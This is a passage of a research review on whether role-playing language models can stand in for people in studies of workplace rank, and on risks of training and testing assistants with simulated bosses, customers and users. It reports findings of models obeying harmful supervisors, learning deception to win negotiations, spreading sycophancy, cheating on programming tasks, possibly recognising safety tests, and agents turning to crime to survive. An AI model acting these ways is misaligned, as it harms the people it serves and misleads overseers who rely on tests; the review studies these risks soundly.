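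The research lacks a comparison with the base model. A base model can't reliably follow a role prompt, but it can continue a transcript that opens with a principal talking to a teacher. A researcher can then count the pronouns in the continuation.

Researchers have compared base and post-trained models on other abilities, with different results. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could detect emotion as accurately in base models as in post-trained ones, which suggests that pre-training supplies that ability. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can recognise their own writing, while base models can't. Sensitivity to rank could come from either pre-training or post-training.

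### Different causes for different effects

The pronoun effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is the best evidence that models reproduce human patterns. It appeared without any instruction in the role prompts, and it persisted in both models even when they were asked to stop. The models may have learned it directly from text or through characters, and no experiment so far can distinguish between these two explanations.

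Barkett's 35-point gap comes mostly from an instruction in the prompt about whose judgement counted. The gap was far smaller when the prompt gave only credentials. Instructions probably also explain the effect of Luo and colleagues' harmful supervisors, who told the worker outright to skip checks.

The character explanation best fits Wang's auditors and the "agreeable" teachers in Zakazov and colleagues' version of Milgram's experiment, who stopped early out of concern for the learner. In both cases, the models acted on an idea of what such a person is like, even when this meant disobeying the person in charge.

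The small advantages of senior agents in persuasion and harmful requests are harder to explain. They don't seem to come from following an instruction, because asking for more authority bias didn't enlarge them and asking for none barely changed the ratio between the ranks. If the advantages are real and not errors by the LLM judge, the remaining explanations are patterns or characters.

The cause matters to anyone who writes prompts for teams of agents. If the model is following an instruction, deleting "her judgement takes precedence" should remove most of the effect. But if the model learned the behaviour from human text, the effect may remain for as long as the prompt calls one agent the manager.

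## Can role-played simulations stand in for people in research?

A model that treats bosses, subordinates and peers as people do could be useful to researchers even if nobody knows how it learned to. If simulated employees hid bad news from their bosses as often as real employees do, a psychologist could study thousands of them without recruiting anyone. Researchers call such stand-ins silicon samples or synthetic respondents, and a stand-in for one particular person a digital twin. Most of the evidence about them comes from opinion surveys and simple choices, so it only indirectly shows how well they simulate the effects of rank.

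### The case for simulated participants

Simulated survey answers cost far less than human ones, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, which reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Simulated participants also don't tire, and researchers can put them in situations that would harm a person. The Milgram simulations described earlier, for example, didn't require a volunteer to believe he was hurting someone.

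The best argument for using simulations to study rank may be the control they give experimenters. Wang could give an auditor agent the same challenge from a partner and from a colleague, with nothing else changed. An experimenter can even delete an agent's whole background and run the scene again, which is impossible with a person.

Simulated participants often correctly predict which treatments work. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4, now an old model, simulate the participants in each condition, and took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's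 pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that weren't yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain it. But the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

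Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took other tests. They repeated the survey and tests two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were. A 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, and the table gives its results for the General Social Survey. The model had no access to the answers it had to predict.

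| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

When the simulation had only demographic details, it predicted people's answers barely better than always guessing the most common answer. When it had the interview and survey answers, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between that accuracy and people's consistency in their own answers.

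It did much worse on economic games played for real money. With the full information, its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. These games are closer to research on rank than the survey is, because they measure what people do when something is at stake.

The simulations also exaggerated experimental effects. In five published experiments, including one on how power affects trust, the median effect was 4.9 times too large even with the full information. This could badly mislead a researcher who used simulations to plan a study. Effect size is often given as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, each condition needs about

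*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people. A true effect of 0.2 requires 392 people per condition. A simulation that put it at 0.98 would suggest 17.

Park and two others on the team co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people. A fourth member, Robb Willer, holds equity in the company and also worked on the study of 70 experiments. The team says it designed its own study and collected the data before the company existed.

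### The case against them

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, objects to simulated respondents partly on principle. It argues that the point of a poll is to ask real people what they think, however well AI comes to imitate their answers. Pew also tested the method in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), which found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and were almost unanimous on some answers. An office simulation with the same fault would exaggerate modest differences between managers and staff.

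*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Science Advances*, describes a large test of digital twins. Gupta reported on it for Science News in September 2026, in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. The team ran 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. The 1,784 participants had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The team gave those answers to GPT-4.1 and asked it to respond to the new studies as each person would.

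Peng and colleagues took the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, divided it by the range of the scale, and subtracted the result from 1 to get accuracy. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins of people with high answers give high answers too.

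| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic details did (p = .37). They did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom. The team also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best results.

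Averages over many twins weren't very accurate either. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.352 standard deviations, and adding more twins can't remove this error because it isn't random. The average of an unbiased sample of *n* people has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. Setting this equal to (0.352σ)² gives *n* ≈ 8, so the whole panel of twins estimated the average about as accurately as eight real people would.

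The correlation is low partly because people's answers to these questions are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the new questions, matched the program when it was trained on about 180 people's answers.

The results probably differ from Park and colleagues' because the questions were different. Park's model predicted attitudes to politics, religion and family from an interview about the person's life and from answers to other questions in the same survey. Peng's twins were tested in new studies on unrelated subjects. HugAgent, a test described in Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), showed a similar difference within one experiment. Researchers from MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about subjects such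 as public surveillance and health care. The best model inferred people's current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy. In new hypothetical situations the best accuracy was 68.6%, while people agreed with their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time.

Longer interviews didn't reliably help with the new situations, and one model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the interviews got longer. GPT-4o had particular trouble predicting whether someone would change their mind. On health care, it was right only 49.4% of the time, although when it did predict a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. Research on deference depends on this ability, since the question is whether Lee will change his mind after Dana disagrees.

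### Matched groups choose a leader

*To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test on a question of rank. It compared how groups of people and matching groups of agents chose leaders. The 748 human participants worked in groups of four, half of them men. Each group discussed how to survive a shipwreck. The members then rated their own willingness to lead, and the group elected one of the two most willing. The leader's score on a further survival task decided everyone's bonus. People saw each other's names, pronouns and avatars in 88 groups, and only animal aliases such as "Bear" in the other 99.

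Each person had a matching agent, with a persona built from that person's demographic details and survey answers. The agents read the human group's discussion, then rated their willingness to lead and voted. The team also reran the 99 groups that had aliases, this time without giving the agents personas. The table shows how often the agents elected the same leader as the people did. Picking a leader at random would match the people's choice 25% of the time.

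| Model | Names and pronouns visible | Aliases | Aliases, no personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.6% | 35.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.4% | 37.4% | 22.2% |

With names visible, the human groups elected men 65% of the time. Picking one of the two men at random would have matched 32% of their choices, so favouring men doesn't fully explain how often GPT and Gemini matched them. Claude hardly beat chance in this condition.

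None of the figures without personas differs significantly from chance, and Qian and colleagues conclude that agreement with people disappeared. This conclusion is a little too strong. Without personas, GPT and Gemini each matched only six fewer groups out of 99, which could easily be chance, and Gemini's 33.3% is still some way above 25%. Only Claude's drop of 15 points is large. The personas contained survey answers as well as demographic details, so the result doesn't show that demographic details alone made the difference.

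Qian and colleagues describe GPT and Gemini as mirrors of human bias and Claude as a mask that hides it, because Claude's groups elected better leaders. When names were visible, the leaders elected by human groups scored on average 14.5% below their group's best member, compared with 2% in Claude's groups. In the terms used earlier, Claude would be following an injunctive norm and the other two models a descriptive one.

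A more mundane explanation is that the best scores were often tied. A man and someone who wasn't a man shared the best score in 36% of the human groups and 93% of Claude's. The Claude agents evidently performed so alike that almost any choice of leader was a good one, so we can learn little from their choices about how well they judge leadership.

The agents also never talked to each other. In trials, conversations written by models went in directions that human ones never took, so the team used only human discussions. By contrast, most of the experiments on rank described so far rely on conversations between agents. The three models were their makers' newest publicly available small models in April 2025. More recent models might converse more naturally, but this would need to be tested.

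### How a simulation can mislead

A simulation can be sensitive to details of a prompt's wording or format that people would ignore, and it can miss details that they would notice. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) reviews earlier work that found both problems. In some cases, changing only the format of a prompt had dramatic effects on a model's answers. In another, a team reworded moral scenarios so that they looked much the same but meant something different. People changed their judgements, while the models gave nearly identical ratings. The conflicting pronoun studies show that this affects simulations of rank too.

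A model can reproduce a famous result from its training data without simulating the process behind it. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. Their digital twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports a similar pattern in opinion polling. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. The researchers' company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it too has a commercial interest in the answer. Training data doesn't explain every match, since Ashokkumar and colleagues also had success with unpublished experiments.

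Simulated people also vary too little, since each is the same model with a different description attached. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues' simulated survey answers had 70% of the human spread when the model was given only demographic details, and 87% when it was given the full information. Too little spread also inflates effects, because *d* is the difference between conditions divided by the spread. At 70% of the true spread, a correct difference gives an effect 1.4 times too large. The demographic simulations' experimental effects were 8.2 times too large, so most of the inflation probably comes from exaggerated differences between conditions.

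When a model also scores the results, its biases can affect the scores. Peng and colleagues had people and their digital twins rate the creativity of ideas, and the twins rated ideas lower for coming from humans. A model scoring human and simulated employees might also rate the humans lower if it could see which were which. The study of job pairs carries a related risk because GPT-5 judged its own conversations along with others.

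Another problem arises before the simulation starts, when a model writes the characters. A model asked to describe a thousand employees will fill in plausible details, and those details can all lean the same way. Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab report that richer descriptions of simulated people make their answers more progressive. A researcher might well trust a longer description more because it looks more realistic. In a study of rank, the equivalent would be a thousand trainees who are all eager, polite and grateful for feedback.

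Finally, researchers can reach different conclusions depending on which of several defensible set-ups they choose. Cummins combined 28 settings of nine models with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions, which made 252 versions of one simulation. The versions varied widely in how well they matched 85 real people, and those that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Cummins also repeated part of a published study with 66 alternative set-ups, and the correlation between human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried many set-ups and reported only the best could claim success with a method that usually fails.

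### Whose hierarchy?

Even a simulation that matched people perfectly would match a particular group of people. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, the gaps in accuracy by education and income were smaller when the model had the interviews and survey answers, and no larger than the gaps in how consistently people answered. Both studies and the 70 experiments used Americans.

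Findings about rank in one country are a poor guide to others. Psychologists use the term "power distance" for how far the less powerful members of a society accept that power is unequal, and surveys find large differences between countries. Languages also differ in how they mark rank. In Korean and Japanese, a speaker's choice of verb forms depends partly on the listener's standing, so even a remark about the weather can show rank. English has no such system, and counting uses of "I" and "we" can't substitute for one.

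Disagreement may also be indirect. An employee who thinks the manager's date is wrong might say so, or might remark that the date could be a little difficult. Scoring only the first reply as disagreement would count the second as obedience, whether it came from a person or an agent.

Very little research tests this directly, and none of the agent experiments on rank described so far compared agents with people from several cultures. Telling an English-speaking agent that it is Korean wouldn't be enough, because the model might exaggerate cultural differences, as Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between American groups. A better test would run the same workplace scene in Korean and English, with agents and with employees from Korea and an English-speaking country. Native speakers would score the replies to show whether the difference between the two countries is the same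 among agents as among people.

### A test of simulated employees

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether simulated employees contradict their managers as often as real ones do. The figures in this example are invented.

For the human part, researchers could hire 2,000 people for two hours of clerical work at a warehouse company. A manager approves their work and decides their bonus, which gives the manager real power over them. Each worker receives many routine messages and one with a mistake. The stock sheet lists 84 pallets, but the message says, "We have 48 pallets, so I'll book one lorry. Please confirm." Half the workers receive it from the manager and half from a fellow clerk. The wording is the same for both groups, and the senders' names rotate. At the end, workers have to find the number on the sheet, which shows whether they could have spotted the mistake. The researchers then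 explain the deception.

The agents do the same job as the real workers, with the same messages. Their personas come from the workers' answers to a short questionnaire, not from a model. The role prompt states the job and who the manager is, but not whose judgement counts. People write ten paraphrases of this prompt. The study uses at least four models from different companies, with a separate verdict for each. There are 5,000 replies per condition, spread evenly over the ten paraphrases.

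After someone removes any titles from the replies, two people score them without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote each one. A reply counts as a contradiction if it corrects or questions the number, however politely. If there are too many replies to read, an LLM judge could score the rest, but only after its scores have been shown to agree with the human scorers' in every condition, checked separately for replies from people and from agents.

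Let *H* be the rate of contradiction among humans and *A* the rate among agents, with *m* for a message from the manager and *e* for one from an equal. The simulation has to match two things: the rate towards managers, *A*ₘ − *H*ₘ, and the effect of rank,

*D* = (*A*ₑ − *A*ₘ) − (*H*ₑ − *H*ₘ).

The equal-rank condition is essential because an agent might contradict managers as often as people do, but for the wrong reason, such as overlooking everyone's mistakes.

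Before running the agents, the researcher publishes the criterion, model versions, settings and rules for excluding replies. A model passes if the 95% intervals for both quantities lie entirely between −10 and +10 points. It fails if either interval lies entirely outside that range, or if any of the ten prompts reverses the effect of rank. Any other result is undecided. The usual test for a significant difference would be unsuitable because a model could pass just because the study was too small to detect a difference.

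| | Contradict an equal | Contradict the manager | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model A | 67% | 65% | 2 points |
| Model B | 95% | 77% | 18 points |

Model A speaks up to managers at close to the human rate, but rank barely changes how often it speaks up. Model B has nearly the right gap between ranks but speaks up too often. To judge whether the results are precise enough to fail either model, the researcher needs the standard error of *D*. If the replies are independent, this is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four groups, where *p* is a group's rate and *n* its size. With 1,000 people and 5,000 agent replies per condition, it is about 2.2 points for model A. Model A's *D* is −18, with an interval from about −22 to −14, so it fails. Model B's *D* passes, but the model also fails because its rate towards managers is 17 points too high,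 give or take 3.

The number of human participants limits the precision. With only 200 people per condition, the interval for *D* would extend about 9 points either way, and a model could pass only if its gap was almost exactly right. Even millions of extra agent replies wouldn't help. If results differ across the ten prompts, the replies aren't independent, and the intervals should be wider to allow for that.

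The 10-point margin also makes sense only if the human gap is fairly large. If the human gap were 5 points, a model with no gap could pass, so the test should be considered uninformative if rank affects people that little. Temporary workers risk less than permanent staff when they correct a manager, so a pass would apply only to people in a similar position.

A further round could test the fourth grade of match, the *response when conditions change*. The researcher would add "Tell me if I've got this wrong" to the manager's message and check whether contradictions rose by the same amount among agents as among people. HugAgent's results suggest that this would be the hardest test for agents to pass.

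### When a close match isn't needed

A company that wants to know how many of its employees stay silent needs accurate numbers for its own staff, and a researcher measuring the size of an effect or the spread between individuals needs similar accuracy. Simulated answers must then be checked against people's answers to the same kind of question, which uses up much of the saving. Combining the two sources may be a cheaper compromise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* judges simulated participants unreliable as replacements and mainly studies ways to use a model's predictions without replacing human participants.

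A simulation can help researchers choose which of twenty messages to test on people even if it exaggerates every effect, because it only has to rank the promising ones near the top. Ashokkumar and colleagues examined this use, along with pilot testing and finding published results that need replication.

Piloting a questionnaire with agents seems safer still, since real people will answer the final version. Agents can reveal a missing answer option or a repeated question. They are probably worse at finding questions that confuse people. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, and a participant who understands everything won't notice that a sentence is hard to follow. Using agents as training partners for human managers raises different problems, since the managers learn from them.

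Some studies don't need to match people because their subject is the agents. Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, studied an online society of 33,299 chatbots and found that communities formed around a shared language. This is weak evidence about human friendship, but it directly shows what chatbots do in large numbers. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes Emergence World, where agents live together for weeks or months with access to live news, and some turn to crime. The relevant comparison is with agents that companies use. Vaid's finding that agents copy a teammate's cheating when it has been accepted matters for the same reason, and would matter just as much if no human team had ever behaved that way.

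## What can go wrong when role-played hierarchies are used to train or test models?

Developers also use role-played conversations to train assistants and to test them before release. If a simulated boss or customer behaves oddly, the harm can extend beyond research, because an assistant that has adapted to that behavior will later work with real people.

### From role-play to training data

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that works well under a manager. One model plays Dana, the manager, and the model in training plays Lee. Each model's prompt includes a private goal. Dana might want the stock count finished by Friday, while Lee wants to avoid a weekend shift. After they talk, an LLM judge reads the conversation and scores how well Lee did. The developer can train the model to imitate Lee's side of the best conversations, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which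 makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The developer can then repeat the process with the updated model as Lee.

Researchers have documented both methods in Sotopia, a simulated social world where pairs of characters with private goals negotiate, persuade each other or collaborate. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the first in *SOTOPIA-π*, filtering conversations by an LLM's ratings. Their small model reached its goals about as well as a GPT-4 agent, but they found that LLM judges overestimate models trained this way.

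Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, used reinforcement learning. GPT-4o first played both characters, then scored each finished conversation and each line's contribution to it. The reward for line *t* was

*r*ₜ = *G* × *A*ₜ,

where *G* is the score for the whole conversation and *A*ₜ, between 0 and 1, is the line's contribution. The team calculated this for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, and averaged the three on a common scale. A second model learned to predict the rewards from the conversation so far, and its predictions guided the training of Qwen 2.5 7B. With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 out of 10 for reaching its goals in Sotopia's hard scenarios, against 6.97 for GPT-4o itself.

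The team also had people rate conversations with a different partner model:

| Training method | GPT-4o's score for reaching the goal | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reinforcement learning, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the model didn't just learn to score well with its judge, since the gains also appeared with other judges, other partners and people. The human scores support a real improvement over SOTOPIA-π, but the gain was 0.48 points, about half the 0.97 points in GPT-4o's scores. Adding the other two rewards raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points and human scores by only 0.09.

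Rewarding a model for reaching a goal can also encourage deception. The team notes that a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation. Similarly, a manager agent rewarded whenever its staff agree could learn to mislead or pressure them, unless the scoring penalises such behaviour.

### Assistants as simulated people

In these systems, the partner is usually an ordinary assistant with a role prompt. Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that this is the wrong kind of model. A base model learns by minimising the average of −log P(*u* | *c*), where *u* is what somebody wrote and *c* is the context. With enough representative text, its probabilities should approach those of human writing, including the rude, confused and half-finished parts. Post-training then rewards helpful answers, which narrows the model's output, so a post-trained model prompted to play a user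 writes an assistant's version of what a user should say.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) show this narrowing in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They had simulated users ask a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it stayed in role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. UserLM-8b, a simulator the team trained from a base model on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT, stayed in role 94% of the time.

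*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. The paper also used an index from 0 to 100 to measure how closely simulators matched people in conversational behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

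Kang proposes using base models instead. To keep them on topic, a "Tandem" system has a base model write several replies and an assistant model choose one without rewriting it. The assistant can reject nonsense, though it could presumably still favour the politest reply.

### Do base models do better?

Kang's tests cover seven model families and five collections of conversations. They measure how poorly a model predicts real human messages, using the average of −log P per token. On messages from Reddit, the base version of Qwen3 14B scored 2.59 and the post-trained version scored 4.45. The difference was much smaller for Mistral Small, at 2.37 against 2.60.

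A faithful simulator should also predict human messages about as well as its own. Post-trained Qwen falls far short of this, with a surprisal of 1.19 for its own messages and 4.45 for human ones. But post-trained Mistral (2.35 and 2.60) is closer to balance than its base version (2.85 and 2.37), so the harm from post-training varies greatly between models.

Naous and colleagues' results conflict with Kang's on untuned base models. Naous and colleagues measured perplexity (the exponential of average surprise, where lower is better) on real users' messages to ChatGPT. When given the user's general aim, Llama 3 8B scored 48.1 as a base model and 21.4 after post-training, while UserLM-8b scored 4.3. The results may differ because Kang predicted messages in conversations already under way, while Naous and colleagues included opening messages. They did find that a base model was a better starting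 point than a post-trained one for further training on users' messages.

As an assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and coding tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues call the lower figure more realistic, but they had no human users to compare it with. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the required information, against 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the task. The assistant may therefore have failed some tasks because it wasn't given enough information to solve them.

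Zhou and colleagues' study included human users, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent at the start of a conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of such specialised models to difficulty following complex role instructions. UserLM-8b is also small, so its result isn't evidence against larger models trained the same way. The evidence for training simulators on what people actually wrote is stronger than the evidence for using an unmodified base model. None of these tests compared how simulated people of different ranks behave.

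### Partners who are too easy to please

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how training with an unrealistic simulated user affects an assistant. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. Three of the simulated users were assistant models playing the role of a user, and a fourth was the same model after training on real users' messages.

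The table shows LLM judges' scores out of 100 with two of these users, and how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one. WildBench is a set of tasks from real conversations, also scored by LLMs. The last column comes from 283 people who compared assistants side by side while writing something such as a blog post.

| User in training | Score with simple role-played user | Score with user trained on human messages | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
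|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Simple role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with varied personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | not tested |
| Trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training raised the assistant's score with the simple role-played user by 20 points, but people preferred the trained assistant only 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). Training may have had a small benefit for people, but much less than the training scores suggested. Using a larger model to play the user didn't make the training significantly better.

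This is direct evidence that gains with a role-played partner may not carry over to people. Suh and colleagues blame the partner's predictable, cooperative behaviour, but this is an inference because they didn't vary politeness or compliance separately. It seems reasonable to infer further that a manager agent trained on staff who always agree would handle a real objection badly, although the experiment used small assistants and, with people, only writing tasks.

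Rewarding the simulated person for seeming realistic may make the problem worse. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained simulated speakers on an LLM judge's scores. The scores rose, but the speakers became verbose, too accommodating, and much worse at predicting real human replies.

### Deference and obedience in one package

A model could match people perfectly and still be unsafe. For example, a faithful simulation of Milgram's volunteers would usually give the 450-volt shock. Training models to defer as real subordinates do may also teach them to obey bad orders. Science News describes this trade-off in its report on Vijjini and colleagues, who suggest that developers consider it in safety tests and add safeguards.

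The experiment assigned ranks through prompts and did not train any model to defer, so the claim that such training would increase harmful obedience is an inference.

There is also some reason to think that harmful compliance can be reduced without removing other responses to rank. A prompt almost stopped GPT-5's harmful compliance, but not its pronoun effect. SOTOPIA-π's training on social role-play improved the model's safety, although the role-play didn't concern rank. A developer could therefore try to train an agent that accepts its manager's choice of date but refuses to falsify the stock count.

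If training did teach obedience, a warning in the prompt might not be enough to remove it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3 4B to accept harmful requests. With no system prompt, it accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%. The original model accepted none, with or without that instruction. This training was extreme, so the exact figure is weak evidence about role-play.

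### Habits that escape their role

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from ChatGPT, which offered a "Nerdy" personality whose system prompt cast it as a "playful and wise AI mentor". In training, the reward for this personality happened to give higher scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so on average a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

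The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that personality's prompt. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred beyond that personality, and that reusing the model's own responses as training examples may have spread it further. Nothing suggests that the personality's seniority as a mentor mattered, but habits of deferring or giving orders could spread in the same way.

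Zhao and colleagues studied when this happens. They taught two small models four behaviours, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 trained models. They then tested each model under other prompts too. Their measure of how far a behaviour stays in its role is

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts.

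Behaviours spread more to other prompts when the model's internal activity under the training prompt was similar to its activity as the default assistant. The average correlation between distance from the default and how much a behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt was 0.72 in Qwen3 4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen learned to cheat on programming tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it cheated in 69.0% of cases under that prompt and 69.5% under the others.

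These prompts weren't designed to compare ranks, but an obliging trainee is probably closer to the default assistant than a domineering boss is. If so, a model that learns to give in while playing a trainee would be especially likely to give in when it has no role, though nobody has tested this.

Bad conduct can also spread between subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and tested them in others. The two rates approximately followed

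Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒₜₕₑᵣ) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*ₜᵣₐᵢₙₑd),

where *p* is the rate of bad answers in each field and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve. The slope β shows how strongly the rate in the other field rises with the rate in the trained one. For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal, so a model that flattered users in 60% of legal answers would do so in roughly 60% of financial ones. Deference to a boss isn't the same as flattering a user, but the two are close enough for this to be a warning.

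*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training a model to play a character could produce fluent role-play with little change in what the model internally treats as true. Training on harmful material changed what the model treats as true much more broadly. Even when a model picks up only a role's manner and not its beliefs, that manner can spread, as OpenAI's goblins show.

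### Testing a model as an employee

Some safety tests, such as Workerville, give a model a job, a set of rules and an opportunity to break them. The customer-service benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, τ-bench, works the same way. The agent has to follow an airline's or a shop's policies while a simulated customer asks for bookings, refunds and changes.

A failure in a role-played test shows that a model can behave badly under the test's conditions, which is useful to know even if those conditions are unusual. It doesn't show how often the model will behave badly in real use, because that depends on how common such conditions are and whether the model would also fail without the role. For example, few real workers have a boss as bad as Workerville's harmful supervisors or face a temptation in every task.

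A passed test is harder to interpret than a failed one. If a model behaves safely in all of *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval). So 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. This limit applies to real conversations only if the simulated partner behaves like real partners.

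Simulations can overestimate or underestimate how well an agent works with people. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries and found that simulation overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved success rates by up to 9 points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

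The scoring can also be wrong. When people rated conversations that τ-bench had checked automatically, they judged 70.6% of those marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the automatic check. But customer satisfaction is also a doubtful standard for a safety test, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the rules forbid.

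A model may also recognise the test, as gpt-oss-120B seemed to do when a prompt named a famous conformity experiment. A model that does this could behave well as an employee in the test, then stop doing so in an office that doesn't look like an experiment.

### Remedies that have some evidence behind them

The evidence best supports using human data. In Suh and colleagues' study, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained version only when the simulator used to train it had learned from real messages. Real opening messages improved results on WildBench with little downside, and varied personas worked about as well. But persona prompts can also make a model less like people. When Zhou and colleagues wrote one for GPT-5 mini based on their own findings, its similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks.

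Testing an assistant with a simulator it didn't train with is an easy way to find problems. In the table above, the assistant trained with simple role-play looked as good as any other until it was tested with the simulated user trained on human messages. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends checking the simulated user itself before using its conversations. Replaying a real customer's messages doesn't work well, because an answer like "that one" makes no sense if the agent has asked a different question.

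Zhou and colleagues suggest running most comparisons with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the agents rank in the same order. That would cost far less than replacing the simulators with people in every comparison.

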